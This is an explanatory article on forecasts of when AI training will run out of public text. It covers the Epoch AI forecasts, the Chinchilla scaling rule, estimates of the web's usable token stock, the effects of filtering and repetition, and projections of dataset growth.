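# Forecasting when AI will run out of training data: extrapolating trends, reading the error bars, and combining models with expert judgement

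## What a forecast of data exhaustion claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text. Developers collect web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and train a model to predict, piece by piece, how each text continues. Since 2010 these collections have grown far faster than people add text to the internet. Since 2022 forecasters have therefore tried to estimate when the largest training collection will match the whole usable supply of text. They usually call this data "exhaustion" or a "data wall".

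The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in machine learning. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) projected that language models would use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger estimate of the supply and gave a median date of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

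These dates refer to something narrower than the word "exhaustion" suggests, and it takes a few technical terms to say what.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

A token, the unit of text that a language model processes, is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A token averages about 0.8 English words, so a 100,000-word novel is roughly 125,000 tokens. In these forecasts, dataset size means the number of distinct tokens a model learns from. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) gives the example of a person who learns to identify bird species from 100 photographs. That person's training set has 100 data points, no matter how often they look at each photograph. Developers can run a model over the same text several times during training, and they call each full pass an epoch.

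Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training consists of nudging them until the predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). Each parameter costs about six operations per token, which gives a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore faces a choice, because the same money pays for a large model and little text or for a smaller model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best split. Working at DeepMind, they trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. One of the equations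 they fitted to the results has the form

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants that the experiments pin down. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the data grow. Enlarging the model does nothing for the data term, so a developer who only builds bigger models gets less and less for each additional operation. The best course is to increase both in about equal proportion: double the model, double the tokens.

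The rule comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters should be trained on about 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model of that size, on that much data. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

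Training in this proportion is "compute-optimal". Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more tokens per parameter than the rule prescribes, because smaller models are cheaper to run. This is called "overtraining", which does not mean repeating data. For example, Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly ten times the compute-optimal amount for its size.

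The worry about running out of text grew directly out of the Chinchilla result. An earlier scaling law, published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, had recommended putting most additional compute into model size. A thousandfold increase in compute calls for six or seven times as much text under Kaplan's exponents, but about 32 times as much under Chinchilla's. Most of the largest models of 2020 and 2021 had used around 300 billion tokens whatever their size, and at that level nobody had much reason to ask how much text there was.

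Later in 2022 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, argued in the essay "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would therefore soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. Villalobos and colleagues cite the essay as the background to their first forecast. The essay relied on the fitted equation above, and Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a later attempt at replication, found that Hoffmann's constants fit the data poorly. This weakens the essay's exact numbers more than its main argument, because Hoffmann and colleagues also reached the rule of growing model and data together by two other methods that do not use the equation.

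### Two curves and a date

A forecast of data exhaustion extrapolates two curves, the 
size of the datasets used to train notable language models and the supply of public text, and estimates when they will meet. In Epoch AI's list, the datasets grew about a hundredfold in five years, from about 0.37 trillion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla in 2022, 15 trillion for Llama 3 in 2024 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in 2025. Villalobos and colleagues assume that the supply of public text grows by between 0% and 10% a year. Even at 10%, it would grow only 1.6-fold in five years, so the curves must meet if both trends continue.

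The supply curve shows the effective stock of text, not all the text in the world. To estimate it, the forecasters begin with a raw stock, meaning all text of a stated kind. In the 2024 paper, this is the text on public web pages that a search engine could index. They remove text that is too low in quality to help a model, then add the gain from training on the remainder several times. Villalobos and colleagues put the effective stock on the order of 300 trillion tokens. Because this figure includes repetition, a developer who reaches the crossing date would need fewer than 300 trillion different tokens.

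The scaling rule can also be used to estimate the size of the training run at the crossing. In the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, the curves meet at around 400 trillion tokens, well within the uncertainty of their stock estimate. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of that size would train a model with 20 trillion parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, which gives about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is about 100 times the compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025 and Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

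The claim that AI "is running out of data" has no definite meaning until the forecaster specifies which text they are counting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the stock of high-quality text on the public internet at about 10 trillion tokens and describes current datasets as approaching that limit. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are already well past it. By one count developers have run out, while by the other they have years to go, because the two counts define usable text differently.

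### Four claims that get run together

People who cite the forecast often attach more to it than it contains. At least four different claims circulate under the name of exhaustion:

1. The largest training dataset has become as large as the effective stock of public human text.
2. No further human text exists.
3. Language models stop improving.
4. Training compute stops growing.

The two curves support only the claim about the dataset and the stock. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, describes datasets "roughly equal in size to the available stock" of public human text.

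A forecast that public data will run out covers only part of the text people have written. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed content platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, several times the effective stock. They exclude this text mainly because of privacy law and because competing companies control the pieces. People also keep writing. Elon Musk made a much broader claim, quoted in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*: "We've exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". In the same article, Andrew Duncan of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, connects the remark with an academic forecast that public data could run out by 2026. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) restates the forecast as a well of text that "will run dry", which is also misleading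 because training on a text does not remove it. After the crossing, developers would still have all the text they had before, but they would lack a larger collection of the same kind for the next model.

Villalobos and colleagues explicitly decline to infer from the crossing that models will stop improving, since developers could still enlarge their models, use text more efficiently or turn to other kinds of data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), by contrast, moves within two sentences from projections of a text shortage to "a plateau in performance". Villalobos and colleagues doubt that public human text alone can sustain scaling beyond this decade, and they expect developers to find a way around the shortage, but these are judgements about research and investment that do not follow from the curves. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is similarly careful.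 It defines the data wall as a lack of suitable data for training ever larger models and leaves open how far AI-generated data could make up the difference.

Forecasters can expect data to run out without expecting the growth of training compute to slow much. In the 2022 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues expected the high-quality stock to be gone before 2026, but they put only about a 20% chance on a lack of data significantly slowing the growth of training compute by 2040. They got that probability by polling Epoch's staff and taking the geometric mean of the answers. Epoch has kept the two questions separate in later work. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* lists data scarcity as one of four possible constraints on compute, along with electric power, chip manufacturing and the unavoidable delays inside very large computations. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch report, projects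 that the largest training runs of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest when it was written, and one of its headings reads "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might".

### Reading the date

A forecaster who gives a median of 2028 considers a crossing before 2028 as likely as one after it. An interval shows how sure the forecaster is. An 80% interval from 2026 to 2032 means that they see an 80% chance of a crossing within those years and a 20% chance that it happens earlier, later or never.

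Confidence intervals and prediction intervals look alike on a chart. A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the slope of a trend. Epoch AI, for example, finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. A prediction interval is a range for a single future observation, such as the compute of the next big model, and it is wider because individual models scatter around the trend. The scatter is large. Llama 3, with 15 trillion tokens, and Yi-Large, with 3 trillion in Epoch AI's list, came out within four weeks of each other in the spring of 2024. In Villalobos and colleagues' chart of data usage, the shaded bands are 90% confidence intervals for the projected median, and the dots are individual training runs. A dot can fall outside the band without the projection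 being mistaken, and anyone who reads the band as the likely range for the next model's dataset will often be wrong.

Finally, these forecasts are conditional. Villalobos and colleagues give their dates for the case that "current LLM development trends continue", and in 2022 they called the assumption of continuing trends unrealistic. If developers slow the growth of their datasets, the curves may not cross by 2028, even if the arithmetic was sound. The median and the interval leave out the probability that the trends hold, so a reader who wants to know when the curves will actually meet has to estimate that too.

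## How much usable text exists

Developers announce the sizes of many of their training datasets, but nobody keeps a catalogue of the web, so forecasters have to estimate the supply curve from quantities that are easier to measure. For the 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the raw stock of text, the share worth keeping and the gain from training on it repeatedly. The evidence for these estimates varies a good deal in strength.

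### Counting the pages

The raw stock is a simple product:

raw stock = number of web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

Villalobos and colleagues use an estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion, and an average of 7,000 bytes of text per page. One byte stores one character of plain English and a token covers about four characters, so the average page holds about 1,750 tokens. The 250 billion pages therefore hold roughly 440 trillion tokens.

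To estimate the number of pages in Google's index, they used a method that van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2016. They chose 100 words, from very common to rare, measured how often each occurs in RefinedWeb, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The 100 estimates had a median of 250 billion and a mean of 330 billion. They also cite an article by Shepard (2024) that puts the index at 400 billion documents, which is well inside the interval.

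The interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion shows how much the estimates from the 100 words vary. It would not reflect an error that affects all the words equally. One possible source of such an error is Google's interface for programmers, which Villalobos and colleagues used and which reports about twice as many results as the ordinary search page does for the same word. Another is the share of the web that is in English, which is about 45% in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers draw on, but about 20% according to one observatory of online languages. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the lower share would raise the total by a factor of 2.25. They ruled out changes in word frequency over time as a major source of error, because using frequencies from different years between 2013 and 2021 changed the answer by less than 10%.

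When they simulated the whole calculation, the median raw stock was 510 trillion tokens, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They don't explain why this is higher than the 440 trillion from multiplying the medians, but the lopsided uncertainty in the page count is probably the reason. Multiplying medians gives the median of the product if each factor is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. But the top of the page count's interval is 4.8 times its median, while the median is only 2.5 times the bottom. When the simulation combines the page count with other uncertain factors, this long upper tail raises the median of the product. Drawing the page count from a symmetric curve fitted to the ends of its interval would also raise the result, because the midpoint between 100 billion and 1,200 billion on a logarithmic scale is about 350 billion, above the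 median of 250 billion. The difference between the two estimates of the raw stock is small compared with the sixteenfold width of its interval.

### Why the index looks flat

Google's index does not seem to be growing. Van den Bosch and colleagues tracked its size for nine years and found that it fluctuated around a stable average. This is odd, because the number of internet users grows by about 1.8% a year and the number of Wikipedia pages by 2.6%.

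Villalobos and colleagues suggest several explanations. Links may die about as fast as new ones appear, since studies of "link rot" find that 2% to 16% of links break each year. If so, a developer who has kept old copies of the web has text that the live index no longer contains. Google may instead hold its index to a fixed size to save money, dropping the least useful pages as better ones arrive. The index would then understate the raw stock of text, but perhaps not the stock worth training on. Google and Common Crawl may also mainly cover the Western web, while most new internet users live elsewhere, in which case the real supply is larger and growing faster than it looks.

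Common Crawl's own statistics suggest modest growth. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites them for the claim that web data grows roughly linearly, meaning by a similar amount each year, so percentage growth gradually falls. Villalobos and colleagues assume growth of 0% to 10% a year, which covers both a flat index and slow growth.

### Counting people instead of pages

The other method in the 2024 paper ignores web pages and starts with the people who write. It multiplies the world's population by the share of people online and by the amount of text a user produces in a year, then adds up the years:

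stock = D × sum over all years of (internet users that year ÷ internet users in the reference year)

D is the amount of text produced in the reference year. The share of people online follows an S-shaped curve that starts near zero in 1950 and passes 50% in 2016. This method gives 3,100 trillion tokens, which is about six times the page-based estimate and above the top of that estimate's interval.

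The hard part is estimating how much each person writes. In the 2022 version of this calculation, Villalobos and colleagues assumed between 10,000 and 100,000 words a year and kept the figure constant over time. For scale, five ten-word text messages a day come to about 18,000 words a year. The team's growth curve fitted the history of submissions to Reddit, the discussion site, better than a plain exponential or a plain S-curve. That supports their account of how fast text accumulates, but it doesn't show how much text each user writes.

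The two totals differ mainly because the larger one includes text from closed platforms and private messages, which the forecast leaves out. Adding this text to a high estimate of the indexed web gives about 3,000 trillion tokens. This is probably a fair guess at how much people have written online, but developers can collect only part of it.

### What filtering removes

Much of the indexed web is spam, boilerplate or copies of other pages. Villalobos and colleagues assume, based on two experiments from 2023, that 10% to 40% of the text is good enough to train on.

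In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) started with Common Crawl and removed fraudulent and adult sites by their addresses. They extracted the main text of each remaining page and kept only the English pages, which left 48% of the documents. They then used simple rules to remove repetitive pages, lists of keywords and stray lines such as counters of "likes", which left 23%. Removing duplicates halved that share. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, contained about 5 trillion tokens from little more than a tenth of the original documents.

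That tenth understates the share of good text, because most of the pages removed in the first cut were removed for being in other languages. About a quarter of the English material survived both the rules and the removal of duplicates. To check the quality of what remained, Penedo and colleagues trained models of up to 7.5 billion parameters on RefinedWeb alone. At equal compute, these beat models trained on The Pile, a well-known collection that combines web pages with books and technical papers.

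The other experiment tested how much more text a developer could discard. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to score each passage of web text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. They kept various fractions of the passages and trained models from scratch on each fraction, mostly small ones with 124 million parameters. Keeping the passages with mid-range perplexity worked best. A model trained on the middle 50% predicted unseen text about 1% better than a model trained on everything, and the middle 30% did nearly as well.

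The 10% at the bottom of Villalobos and colleagues' range seems to come from misreading this experiment. Marion and colleagues used a random sample of about 20% of one Common Crawl snapshot to save computing time. In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues treat that 20% as the share left after filtering and halve it to get 10%, but the size of a random sample doesn't measure the quality of the text. The snapshot had also already gone through rule-based filters, so the 30% to 50% is a share of cleaned text rather than of the raw web.

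The range may still be about right. If rules like those of Penedo and colleagues keep half the text and perplexity scoring keeps 30% to 50% of that, between 15% and 25% survives. But the true share could be lower. Villalobos and colleagues found an average of about 640 tokens per page in 1,000 RefinedWeb pages, far below the 1,750 per page used to estimate the raw stock. RefinedWeb leaves out menus, footers and advertisements, which would account for some of the gap if the 7,000 bytes include them. This loss of text within pages adds to the loss of whole pages.

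A deeper problem is that the share worth keeping depends on how much compute the developer has. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) found that, for the same total number of training tokens, ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset beat a single pass over the ten times larger collection it came from. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that the advantage of filtering reverses when compute is plentiful. As compute grew, the unfiltered pool of Common Crawl text went from the worst dataset to the best, and this happened sooner for larger models.

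A developer near the crossing date would have a great deal of compute and too little text, which is when discarding text makes the least sense. If the result holds for the largest models, 10% to 40% is therefore too low a share to use at the crossing. So far the result comes from research-sized experiments, so it would be rash to multiply the stock estimate by three or four because of it.

### What repetition adds

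Until recently, developers of large language models mostly trained on each text once, partly because they had enough text and partly because some researchers advised against repeating it. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how repeating text affects performance. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, on as many as 900 billion tokens including repeats. In one set of runs, they fixed the compute and varied how much of the text was new, and in another, they fixed the amount of unique text and varied the model size and the number of passes over the data.

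A few passes turned out to be almost harmless. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equal model trained once on 178 billion. With more passes the benefit shrank, and after about 16 there was little left to gain. They summarised this in a formula:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R*, fitted to the experiments, is about 15 and sets how quickly repeats lose value. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 times the distinct tokens, nearly as much as one pass over four times as much distinct text. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 times the distinct tokens. The total never exceeds 16 times the distinct tokens, however many passes are made.

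This formula has a flaw that matters for large models. It allows repetition to become useless but never harmful, whereas a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues noticed that their formula was too optimistic for runs that failed in this way, such as one with 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and added a penalty to the usual scaling law. The simplest version is

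loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

where D counts all the tokens that the model processes, repeats included. The new last term grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token, so a large model pays more for repetition than a small one trained on the same text.

They then tested the two laws by training the model that each predicted would perform best with 500 million distinct tokens and a compute budget of 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gave 950 million parameters and seven passes over the data. The new law, in its fullest version, gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 19.3, where lower is better.

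Developers can reduce the harm from repetition, though, by raising weight decay, a training setting that continually pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages it from memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it to ten times the usual value cut the penalty by about 70%. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that larger models need even more of it. The best setting was 1.6 for a model of 300 million parameters with 16 passes, and 3.2 for one of 1.4 billion with eight, compared with the usual 0.1. Researchers who leave the setting alone may wrongly conclude that larger models do worse when text is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in masked words, lost most of their apparent advantage in coping with repetition once ordinary models were trained with strong weight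 decay. Some of the harm that early experiments attributed to repetition therefore came from poor training settings.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, give the most direct measurement so far. They trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters and compared each repeated run both with a single pass over the same text and with an equally long run on fresh text. A token in a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after about

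2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

passes, where the tokens again include repeats. That comes to between five and six passes at the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, slightly more than the four or five they measured, and to about ten at 300.

With each repeat worth half as much as new text, five training passes make the stock of text worth 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times its distinct tokens, and ten passes make it worth 5.5 times. The higher figure applies to heavily overtrained models.

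Chai and Xiong also resolve a disagreement over whether larger models tolerate less repetition. When they held the amount of text fixed, the best number of passes over it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the text along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Once training runs use all the available text, the amount would be nearly fixed while developers kept building larger models, so the benefit of repetition should shrink as models grow.

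All of these experiments used models far smaller than those in the forecast. A training run at the crossing would involve about 20 trillion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the largest model that Muennighoff and colleagues trained. The gain from a few passes over the same data is well established for small models, but applying it to the effective stock means extrapolating to much larger ones.

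### Arriving at 300 trillion

With both adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The midpoint of the 10% to 40% range on a logarithmic scale is 20%, and 20% of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion distinct tokens. Repetition must therefore roughly triple the stock, which agrees well with Chai and Xiong's measurements for compute-optimal models.

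The interval is wide mainly because the number of web pages is uncertain. The high estimate of the raw stock is about 16 times the low one, compared with a factor of four for filtering. A reliable figure for the size of the web would narrow the estimate more than better experiments on data quality.

### Whose text counts

The interval in the 2022 paper was about a hundred times wider than that, and much of the extra width had nothing to do with measurement. Villalobos and colleagues made five estimates of the total stock of text, in trillions of words (a word is about 1.25 tokens):

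| What the method counts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text collected by Common Crawl | 96 | 45–284 |
| Websites indexed by search engines | 221 | 52–6,530 |
| YouTube speech, tweets and blog posts, scaled up to the whole internet | 441 | 121–1,460 |
| Everything that internet users write | 2,010 | 647–6,280 |
| Human speech and writing recorded by any digital device | 146,000 | 34,100–428,000 |
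| The five combined | 741 | 69–71,300 |

The largest estimate assumes that each person speaks or writes 5,000 to 20,000 words a day and that digital devices record between 0.5% and 50% of them. It includes phone calls and video meetings, so it is an estimate of a different quantity from the text in a web archive, and more careful measurement would not make the two figures agree.

Appendix A of the 2022 paper lists the inputs to each method, but the rule for combining the methods is in the published code. The combined range suggests that Villalobos and colleagues mixed the five distributions instead of averaging their medians. It starts within the range for Common Crawl and ends within the range for recorded speech, so it still reflects the disagreement between the methods. They said that the top end came from two "highly theoretical" methods, which they trusted least.

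They offered a sensible way to read the result. A single well-funded company such as Google could very likely obtain about 100 trillion words. All the technology companies together have about 1,000 trillion. Humanity might collect about 10,000 trillion in a worldwide effort lasting years, if it recorded every text message, phone call and meeting.

The definition of quality matters just as much, and it explains most of the difference between the 2022 and 2024 dates. Villalobos and colleagues counted only "high-quality" text, identified by its source, when they forecast exhaustion before 2026. They estimated that digitised books, scientific papers and public computer code contained 1.5 trillion to 7 trillion words in total. They assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of the text in existing high-quality datasets, with most of the rest coming from selected web pages. Scaling up by that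 share gave them a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues undermined that definition a year later, when they showed that ordinary web pages, properly filtered, could train models at least as good. If filtered web text counts as usable, the supply is roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens instead of 11 trillion. The estimate grew because researchers learned that they could use text they had previously dismissed, and they may well make a similar discovery again.

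### What is moving the stock now

The 2024 estimate counts any page that a search engine can index as available to developers, which is becoming less accurate. Site owners can post a request not to be crawled, or block crawlers outright. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Publishers also sell access to their text, which leaves it available only to the developers who pay.

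Court rulings may further change which text developers can use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, decided in June 2025, a federal judge in California held that training a model on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Under that ruling, developers can still train on the books if they buy them. A ruling that training itself requires permission would remove much more text from the usable supply.

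Blocking would have to be very widespread to change the median estimate much. If the owners of 30% of web text refused access, the median would fall from 300 trillion to 210 trillion, still well inside the interval. Quality could suffer more, because newspapers and other sites with professional writers have the strongest reasons to refuse, and their text is more likely than average to pass filtering.

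Machine-written pages, by contrast, make the stock look larger than it is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, almost half of the usable distinct text on the web by the estimate above. Most of it presumably stays in private conversations, but whatever people post adds to the number of search results for common words, and a page count based on those results includes it along with human writing. A future estimate by the same method could therefore show the web growing even if the amount of new human text stayed the same or fell. Archives from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoid most of this problem but are fixed in size.

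A single worldwide total also doesn't show how little text there is in most languages. Muennighoff and colleagues note that 100 million tokens is a realistic limit for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering a large multilingual web collection. A compute-optimal model trained on that much text would have only about 7 million parameters. For models trained mainly on such a language, demand for text passed the supply long ago.

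Chinese is a less clear case. It has far more text than Basque, but a count that relies on Google and Common Crawl will miss much of it if they mostly cover the Western web, as Villalobos and colleagues suspect they might. In their tests, a token also covered fewer characters in Chinese, between 2.1 and 3.2 for modern poetry, depending on the model's tokenizer, compared with about four for an English book.

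## How fast the demand for data grows

In the 2024 forecast, the supply of text grows by at most 10% a year, so the gap between supply and demand closes almost entirely because developers enlarge their datasets. Villalobos and colleagues projected dataset growth in two ways. One extends the past trend in dataset size. The other starts from the computing power that developers will probably have and works out how much text they would need to train models with it.

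### Extending the past trend

For the first projection, Villalobos and colleagues took the large language models published between 2010 and 2024, about 80 in all, from Epoch AI's database of more than 300 notable machine learning models. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of dataset size against time, which assumes that datasets grow by the same factor every year. The slope was 0.38 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or about 2.4-fold annual growth. To estimate the uncertainty, they refitted the line to many random resamples of the models (bootstrapping). The 95% interval for the slope was 0.27 to 0.48, or between 1.9-fold and threefold growth a year.

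They then moved the line so that it starts from the largest datasets of 2024:

dataset size in year y = (dataset size in 2024) × 2.4^(y − 2024)

They put the starting value at around 10 trillion tokens, citing Databricks' model DBRX, trained on 12 trillion, and Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion. If growth continued at this rate, the largest dataset would pass a quadrillion tokens by the end of the decade, which is several times the effective stock.

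The growth rate comes from all the notable language models but the starting point comes only from the largest, so the method works only if the largest datasets grow as fast as typical ones, and they may not. In Epoch AI's list, Google's Word2Vec had 33 billion training tokens in 2013 and Qwen3 had 36 trillion in 2025, which is growth of about 1.8-fold a year, just below the interval. The comparison is rough because Word2Vec learned representations of single words and was not a language model in today's sense. Counting from GPT-3 in 2020 instead gives about 2.5-fold a year.

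The estimated growth rate also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI now gives a rate of 3.7-fold a year for language modelling, well above the top of the 2024 interval. The models on its list may explain part of the difference. Nine of them, published between 2015 and 2020, have training sets of exactly 930,000 tokens, presumably because their designers all used the same academic test collection. Such models later disappear from the list, which makes a line through all the points steeper even if the largest datasets grow no faster.

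The list also seems to mix words and tokens. It gives 9 trillion for DBRX, which is about the number of words in the model's 12 trillion training tokens. It gives 1.5 trillion for one size of Llama 2 and 2 trillion for another, although Meta trained both on 2 trillion tokens. This error equals about four months of growth at most, so it hardly affects the slope.

### From compute to data

The second projection starts from the approximation C = 6 × N × D for the training compute of a model with N parameters and D tokens, and puts in the compute-optimal ratio, N = D/20:

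C = 6 × D²/20

D = √(20C/6)

The formula correctly gives 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla's 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. For the 5 × 10^28 FLOP at which the curves were projected to meet, it gives about 410 trillion tokens.

Dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times the compute to use twice the data. If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI (2026) estimates, datasets at a constant 20 tokens per parameter grow about 2.2-fold a year, close to the 2.4-fold growth in the first projection. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because growing compute was one of the main reasons datasets grew.

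Villalobos and colleagues also applied the formula to GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which were missing from the analysis because OpenAI and Google had not published the models' dataset sizes. From a compute estimate of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives 13 trillion tokens, in line with the largest datasets on the list. Epoch AI has since listed an estimate of 4.9 trillion tokens for GPT-4, so the formula can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or three for a single model.

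It is even less reliable at the crossing, which lies nearly five orders of magnitude of compute beyond Chinchilla. Using three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of data grows as compute to the power of 0.50, 0.51 or 0.54. Starting from Chinchilla, an exponent of 0.50 gives about 410 trillion tokens at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and 0.54 gives about 650 trillion. The lower figure is safer, because the 0.54 comes from a fitted equation whose constants Epoch AI failed to reproduce. The best ratio may also depend on the text, since later work cited in Epoch AI's replication found that higher-quality data call for fewer tokens per parameter.

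### Why the second curve bends

The two projections nearly coincide until around 2030. After that the compute-based curve flattens, because compute can't keep growing at its recent pace. Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on a 2022 projection by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla, which allows spending on a training run to rise as high as 1% of world output. Growth has to slow as spending approaches that limit. Villalobos and colleagues also cite chip production, the energy efficiency of processors and the electricity supply to data centres as constraints.

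Newer figures suggest that growth could slow sooner. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while frontier training compute grows fivefold. Leading developers can outpace the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, so it could increase its share at most seven- to tenfold. Developers can also train for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI thinks compute growth could slow after 2027 once training runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. If training compute grew only as fast as chip sales, compute-optimal datasets would grow about 1.6-fold a year.

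Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight, averaging their probability distributions for the size of the largest dataset in each year. They wrote that the historical projection is simpler but "seems to contradict reasonable assumptions about compute scaling", and they thought a mixture of the two represented their uncertainty well. The averaging probably has little effect on the median date of 2028, since the curves are still close together then, but it has more effect on the chance that the crossing happens in the 2030s or never.

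### Training on more text than the rule prescribes

Both the formula and the headline date assume 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers now use far more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. The ratio doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. They looked for the model size and training set that reach a given quality with the least total compute:

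total compute = 6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

Suppose a company wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for its users. Processing those tokens takes 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP with a 13-billion-parameter model and 2.8 × 10^22 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model needs extra training to become as good, but it still saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP overall, or 17%. Heavier use favours smaller models even more. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data.

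This works only if small models keep learning from the extra text. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with up to 6 billion parameters, at ratios from 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that loss kept falling as the ratio rose. Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained at the 10,000 ratio. They also found that scaling laws fitted to ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of additional tokens at extreme ratios.

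To see what overtraining does to the demand for text, replace the 20 in the formula with any ratio k:

D = √(kC/6)

At equal compute, training with five times as many tokens per parameter takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data and a model 2.2 times smaller. At the historical growth rate, datasets grow by that factor in about eleven months. Villalobos and colleagues find that with fivefold overtraining, demand reaches the available stock of data a year earlier, in 2027, and at about 6 × 10^27 FLOP of training compute instead of 5 × 10^28.

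The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 went further, with 214 tokens per parameter. But the ratio varies a great deal within one family of models, because a developer can use the same dataset for all of them. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version on the same 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, and the later 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 16 trillion, or only about 40 per parameter. Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest models to stay closer to the rule because overtraining them is so expensive, and they consider a factor of five reasonable for frontier models.

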